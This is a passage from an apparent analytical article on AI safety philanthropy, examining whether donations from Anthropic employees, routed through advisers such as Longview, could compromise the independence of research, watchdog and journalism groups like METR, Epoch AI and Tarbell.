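Comparing the funders' grants would be a better test. The bulletin counts 226 AI safety grants by Coefficient in 2025 and 89 by SFF, but Longview has no public list. When the *Opinionated Review* criticised its "really low transparency", a Longview grantmaker agreed that there wasn't great public evidence that its work was useful. The grantmaker offered more information to people seriously considering giving over $100,000 to AI safety and to their close advisers. The reviewer replied that some people have probably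 sent donors to Longview without knowing much about what it recommends. A donor who chooses Longview to diversify away from Coefficient should ask which of its recent grants Coefficient had declined or overlooked.

### Whether new funds can be started

Rowe's preferred solution needs people who can run good funds, and Coefficient has struggled to find enough of them for its own funds. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a Coefficient grantmaker estimated that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The grantmaker argued that if Coefficient hires one fewer person, that money usually stays in an account for another year. The post was meant to recruit applicants, which gave the grantmaker a reason to stress the shortage, but Coefficient had also just extended its deadline because too few people had applied.

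A commenter who had worked as a temporary grantmaker for SFF questioned the need for more specialists. SFF recruits people from the community for a month or two, and they allocate millions of dollars. The commenter also named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The Coefficient grantmaker answered that some charities want to limit Coefficient's share of their budget, and that others could use more money but not well enough to meet its standard. Coefficient also wants its staff to find gaps in the field and recruit founders to fill them, which takes far longer than choosing among applications.

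Both can be right, because it seems fairly easy to start a fund that gives more money to established charities, and much harder to start one that finds or creates good new projects. The bulletin lists three funders that made no grants in 2025 but planned to in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, is expected to give $250 million. The other two, Lightcone Commons and the training organisation BlueDot Impact, are expected to give about $24 million between them, compared with $1 billion from Coefficient.

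Regranting has had trouble too. Manifund, a public funding platform, gives budgets to regrantors much as FTX did. The *Opinionated Review* found that many of the best regrantors seemed inactive. Someone from Manifund agreed that they were less active than hoped, though many make their grants late in the year. People with good judgement about AI safety tend to have other jobs, which limit the time they can spend on grantmaking even when they have a budget.

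Donors may have to spread their money across more advisers and funds anyway, because there is so much of it. GiveWell and Coefficient together granted about $1.4 billion in 2025. Lewars doubts that a large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year, which would limit them to about $2.8 billion in 2026. Anthropic employees' pledges and matching shares were worth roughly $66 billion at the listing price. Given over ten years, that would be about $6.6 billion a year, though much of it may go to causes that neither organisation covers.

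Lewars advises donors with $10 million to $100 million to use the big grantmakers and also support a few smaller ones. The same approach makes sense for the employee with $5 million in a DAF. That donor could follow Longview's recommendations for most of the money, give some to a fund that disagrees with Longview, and keep the rest for projects the donor is unusually well placed to judge.

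## Can safety work paid for by AI company staff stay independent?

Giving through several funds protects charities from one grantmaker's mistakes, but it doesn't change where the money comes from. If Anthropic's employees become major donors to AI safety, they will fund research, journalism and campaigns that could cost Anthropic money.

The employee, Longview and the charity each have interests that could affect the independence of this work. The employee draws a salary from the AI company and usually keeps some of its shares, Longview wants the employee to stay a client, and the charity wants another grant next year. Any one of these interests could bias the work even if the others don't. An employee might be happy to fund Anthropic's critics but never hear about them from a nervous adviser, and a charity might soften a report to please donors who wouldn't have minded the original.

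### The critics' argument

A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* set out the worry at length. It comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Donors who work at a frontier AI company, or hold much of their wealth in AI shares, lose money if the industry has to slow down.
2. People avoid offending those who fund them, or who might fund them soon.
3. So criticism of these companies, and advocacy for a pause in AI development, will get less money than it otherwise would, or nobody will propose it.

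The first premise is clearly true of most Anthropic staff. In the earlier example, the later hire keeps $7.5 million of stock and would lose $3.75 million if a law halved Anthropic's value.

The evidence for the second premise is mostly anecdote and analogy. Another commenter on the same post recalled being reluctant to insult Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, even after FTX crashed, in case he became influential again. A critic who wrote on the EA Forum in 2026 pointed to drug companies that pay for doctors' continuing education. The courses tend to favour the sponsors' products, though nobody has to lie. The critic considers a charity captured once depending on its donors makes it less able to publish findings that would hurt them, even if it has no such findings yet.

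The conclusion also depends on donors wanting roughly the same things. Some of Anthropic's thousands of employees may fund its opponents, but employees share colleagues, information and a financial interest, which could push most of their giving in one direction. Hiring probably adds to this, because people who think nobody should build frontier AI rarely apply for jobs there.

Hiring also makes the argument hard to test. If staff give little to pause campaigns, they may be protecting their shares or may honestly think a pause is a bad idea. Transformer reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient could equally have judged that the campaign wouldn't work.

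Holden Karnofsky is another hard case. He co-founded Coefficient, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He has argued for helping AI companies do more to reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down". Critics see this as motivated reasoning, but it is also a sensible position for someone who thinks companies will reject anything that slows them down. Either way, a donor with this position won't fund a pause campaign.

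### How an adviser could avoid a grant

The commenter's most interesting point, about advisers such as Longview, relies on funging, in which one donor's gift to a project frees another donor's money for a different one.

Suppose an adviser has two clients with $1 million each. One works at an AI company and the other has no connection to the industry. A group that evaluates AI models needs $1 million, and so does a campaign for a pause. The outside client would support either but thinks funding the evaluation group is more urgent.

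| What happens | Evaluation group gets | Pause campaign gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the outside client gives | $1 million from the outside client | Nothing |
| The AI employee funds the evaluation group, and the adviser recommends the campaign to the outside client | $1 million from the AI employee | $1 million from the outside client |
| The AI employee funds the evaluation group, and the adviser never mentions the campaign | $1 million from the AI employee | Nothing |

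In the second case, the employee gives nothing to the campaign, but the campaign gets its money only because the employee gave to something else. An employee who understood this might feel tricked and find another adviser. An adviser who fears that reaction may choose the third case and offer the outside client something less contentious. The campaign then loses a donor willing to fund it, and the outside client never learns that the campaign was an option.

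If the outside client would have funded the campaign anyway, the employee's gift frees no money for it, and there is less to object to. Employees also can't object to grants they don't know about. An employee who gives to the Frontier AI Fund might object to something in its reports, but only donors to Longview's private funds see such reports, so an employee who makes only direct grants would rarely know what other clients support. This limited access makes it easier for Longview to recommend unpopular grants, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

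The commenter raised this only as a possibility, and there is no public evidence that Longview has withheld a recommendation for this reason.

### Three replies

The strongest practical reply is that employees' money would make charities less dependent on Coefficient. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, depends heavily on it. Epoch's *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more, and Coefficient gave about $47.8 million of the roughly $50 million for which the page shows amounts. No other donor on the list has ever given Epoch enough to replace Coefficient's funding.

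But another source of money helps Anthropic's critics only if it is more willing than Coefficient to pay for criticism of Anthropic. According to the commenter, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have donated their Anthropic stake, so they no longer gain personally when the company does well. Anthropic's staff still do, so charities that take their money could become freer to disagree with Coefficient but less free to disagree with Anthropic. Employees could also soon give more than Coefficient. Coefficient's AI safety giving was likely to reach about $1 billion in 2026, and employees could equal that by granting 1.5% of their estimated pledges and matching shares each year.

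Another reply is that AI company staff know the industry, which should make them better at telling useful safety research from work that merely sounds impressive. That knowledge helps much less with deciding whether governments should restrict their employer, which is partly a question of politics and values, and one where they have the most to lose. Leif Wenar, the Stanford philosopher, would welcome their efforts to improve the industry, but he told Transformer that they will struggle to resist competitive pressure without "accountability mechanisms for the whole industry".

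One Anthropic employee replied to the charge of bias in an online discussion of whether safety staff should hold equity. The employee has made a legally binding pledge to give half of that equity to charity and expects to donate most of the rest. The employee argued that giving up the shares would change little, because colleagues hold far more stock and want to fund very similar things. Even without shares, the employee said, they would have about 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

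The employee also said they had never noticed themselves worrying about the share price when arguing inside the company for measures that would cost it money. Friends, colleagues and a prestigious job seemed far stronger influences. Someone answered that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee accepted that outsiders had reason to be sceptical.

The 99% argument is convincing about one person's shares, but it makes the problem for the field look worse. If thousands of employees want to fund the same charities, each has a reason to want Anthropic to do well even after giving everything away, and so do the charities. If a group expects $5 million from a DAF that still holds Anthropic shares, a regulation that halves the share price also halves the gift. The DAF could fix this by selling the shares as soon as the lockup allows, but that would not reduce the influence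 of colleagues and careers, which the employee considered more important.

### What recipients will accept

Charities can also refuse the money. Refusing matters most for groups that evaluate AI companies, because a company's safety claims mean little if the people checking them depend on the company. Anthropic's revised safety policy of February 2026 requires outside reviewers of its claims to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" to the kinds of nonprofits that might do this reviewing.

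One obvious reviewer is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers might lose control of their most advanced systems. It has tightened its rules on donations from AI company staff over time. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, provided they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was usually stricter. By November it had ruled out all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", and its *Why donate?* page still carried that rule on 5 December.

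An employee who gives through a DAF still recommends where the money goes, so the words "at the direction of" presumably mean METR won't take it. The rule appears not to cover people who have left an AI company but kept their shares, though METR's fuller conflict-of-interest policy may. The commenter's definition of a conflicted donor does include them, because it is based on wealth as well as employment.

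Refusing this money makes it harder for METR to hire. Barnes explained that METR competes with AI companies for researchers, and that the companies' rapidly rising pay makes fundraising a limit on hiring. The pay and shares that raise METR's staff costs also give AI company employees the money to make the donations it refuses. METR isn't completely independent of the companies, because they give it free access to their models, including for research unrelated to evaluating them.

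Epoch AI, by contrast, accepts company money. It has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including building a mathematics benchmark for OpenAI. Before accepting a partner, it asks whether the work will be public and whether Epoch will control what it publishes, and it aims to charge at least what industry consultants would. It promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, so it has a small conflict of interest like the employees' even when no AI company is paying it. Epoch doesn't lobby or recommend policies, so these ties are probably less damaging than they would be for a campaign group.

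The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses money from frontier AI companies and doesn't currently accept personal donations from their employees. Its existing funding from people worried about AI already attracts criticism. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported on the nonprofits that fund Tarbell, including Coefficient, and on the fellows Tarbell has placed at Time, Bloomberg and The Verge. Donations from people paid to build AI would raise different doubts about Tarbell's journalism.

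| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Money from their employees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Refuses it, but uses free model access | Refuses it |
| Epoch AI | Accepts it for some work | States no rule on its funders page |
| Tarbell Center | Refuses it | Does not currently accept it |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | Not covered by Transformer's survey | Had no published policy in March 2026 |

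Anthropic's donation match makes company and employee money harder to separate than these policies suggest. At the three-to-one rate, three quarters of what an early employee can direct to charity came from Anthropic. A charity that refuses company money but accepts employees' gifts might therefore receive mostly company shares, or the proceeds from selling them.

### Money that passes through a pooled fund

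Longview has given money to Tarbell, and METR names Longview's pooled funds among its supporters. There is no evidence that any AI company employee's money reached either organization through Longview. But Longview's published restrictions on donors don't cover ordinary employees, so it is unclear what happens when an employee gives to a pooled fund that supports a charity with stricter rules.

The grant wouldn't obviously break those rules. Tarbell refuses "personal donations", and a grant from Longview isn't one. METR refuses gifts made at an employee's direction, but Longview's grantmakers decide where a pooled fund's money goes. Longview could go further and keep employees' money in a separate account that never pays for grants to METR or Tarbell. It may already do this, but it hasn't said whether it does.

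Even separate accounts would not solve the funging problem. Suppose the fund has $1 million from employees and $1 million from other donors, and spends the employees' money on technical research. It can then spend all of the other $1 million on METR. Without the employees' money, it might have had to split $1 million between the two. METR would receive none of the employees' money, but its grant would still be larger because they gave.

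A pooled fund makes the source of money harder to see, but it also protects recipients from pressure by any one donor. An Anthropic engineer who dislikes a METR report can't cancel METR's grant, only stop giving to the fund. That is a much weaker threat than a direct donor could make, particularly if the fund has dozens of donors. How well this protects a charity depends on whether Longview would keep supporting one that annoyed several of its clients at once.

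### Proposed remedies

The commenter suggested that charities disclose how much of their funding comes from people with major interests in AI. This takes little effort and lets readers judge a report with the funding in mind. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* similarly requires the publication to disclose the relationship when it covers its funders, which have no say over its stories, and bars its staff from owning shares in companies they cover. For charities funded through Longview to make this disclosure, Longview would have to tell each one what share of a pooled grant came from AI company staff, which it could do without naming anyone.

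Charities could also cap this income. METR's old limit of half was probably too high to protect its independence. Under that limit, a group with a $10 million budget could lose $5 million if these donors turned against it, and few organisations could lose that much without sacking people. A cap of 10% would put only $1 million at risk. The cap should apply to all employees of a company together, since they may react to the same report and their shares will fall at the same time.

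For the most sensitive organisations, the commenter proposed longer funding agreements, with some independent protection against a donor refusing to renew. A watchdog with a budget of $1 million a year can criticise its donors more freely if it receives $5 million at once than if it needs a renewal every January. But a donor who pays everything in advance can't stop if the work turns out to be bad. Paying in advance also fits awkwardly with Longview's practice of investigating a recipient again before recommending a renewal.

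The commenter thinks some AI policy groups should take no large gifts from AI insiders, and that other donors should fund more critical scrutiny of AI work, especially where it affects those insiders. AI company staff would then fund technical research, while people without a stake in AI would fund watchdog groups. Funging would be useful under this arrangement, because the more research the employees fund, the more money other donors have left for scrutiny.

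Longview is well placed to arrange this. *Longview is now offering AI grant recommendations to donors* lists a donor's industry among the factors Longview would consider when matching donors with grants. Longview could use this to send an Anthropic employee's money to a research group and an outsider's money to METR. The same matching could also make it easy for Longview never to show a client who works in AI anything they might dislike.

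### Longview's own funding and safeguards

The largest known contribution to Longview's operational costs is a $15,961,273 grant that Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, made in October 2024. It had previously made four grants for the same purpose, totaling about $4 million, according to its *Longview Philanthropy General Support*.

Longview has some protection from AI company staff because if an angry client leaves, it loses influence over that person's giving but doesn't lose a fee. The protection is only partial, since Longview presumably has to show its own funders that it attracts donors and moves money. Relying on Coefficient for millions of dollars also weakens the case for Longview as a counterweight to Coefficient, because Longview may hesitate to tell clients that Coefficient is making bad grants. If AI company employees covered more of the running costs, Longview would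 depend less on Coefficient but more on those employees.

Longview doesn't appear to have published a conflict-of-interest policy. Its grantmaking and staff pages don't include one, and a web search found none, though it may well have an internal policy. Coefficient published a summary of its own policy when it was called Open Philanthropy, covering how to disclose conflicts and how to handle them when investigating grants.

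Longview has some safeguards. It refuses donations from frontier AI companies, their founders and their board members, which excludes the people with the most money and power at stake. None of the three people on its advisory board is listed as working at an AI company. It also promises that it will "never tell our donors simply what we think they want to hear". The objections in its full reports may help a client reject a bad recommendation, but they can't help a client find good options that Longview never recommends.

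The closure of the Emerging Challenges Fund removed another safeguard. Longview Philanthropy had told donors that support from the fund's 2,000 or more contributors sometimes helped charities show their independence from "major funders and industry actors". No single contributor could put much pressure on a recipient. The remaining private funds rely on far fewer, richer donors, a growing number of whom may work in the industry.

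Longview's known grants suggest that it doesn't avoid the subject of regulation. The Frontier AI Fund has supported advocacy on how governments regulate frontier AI, and the public fund paid for work on AI governance in the United States and Europe. METR and Tarbell both examine AI companies critically. But Anthropic supports some regulation too, and has given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. Grants for regulation in general therefore don't show whether Longview would recommend something its Anthropic clients oppose. A grant to a pause campaign would be better evidence. None is publicly known, but the Frontier AI Fund doesn't name the organisations it supports, so it could have funded one.
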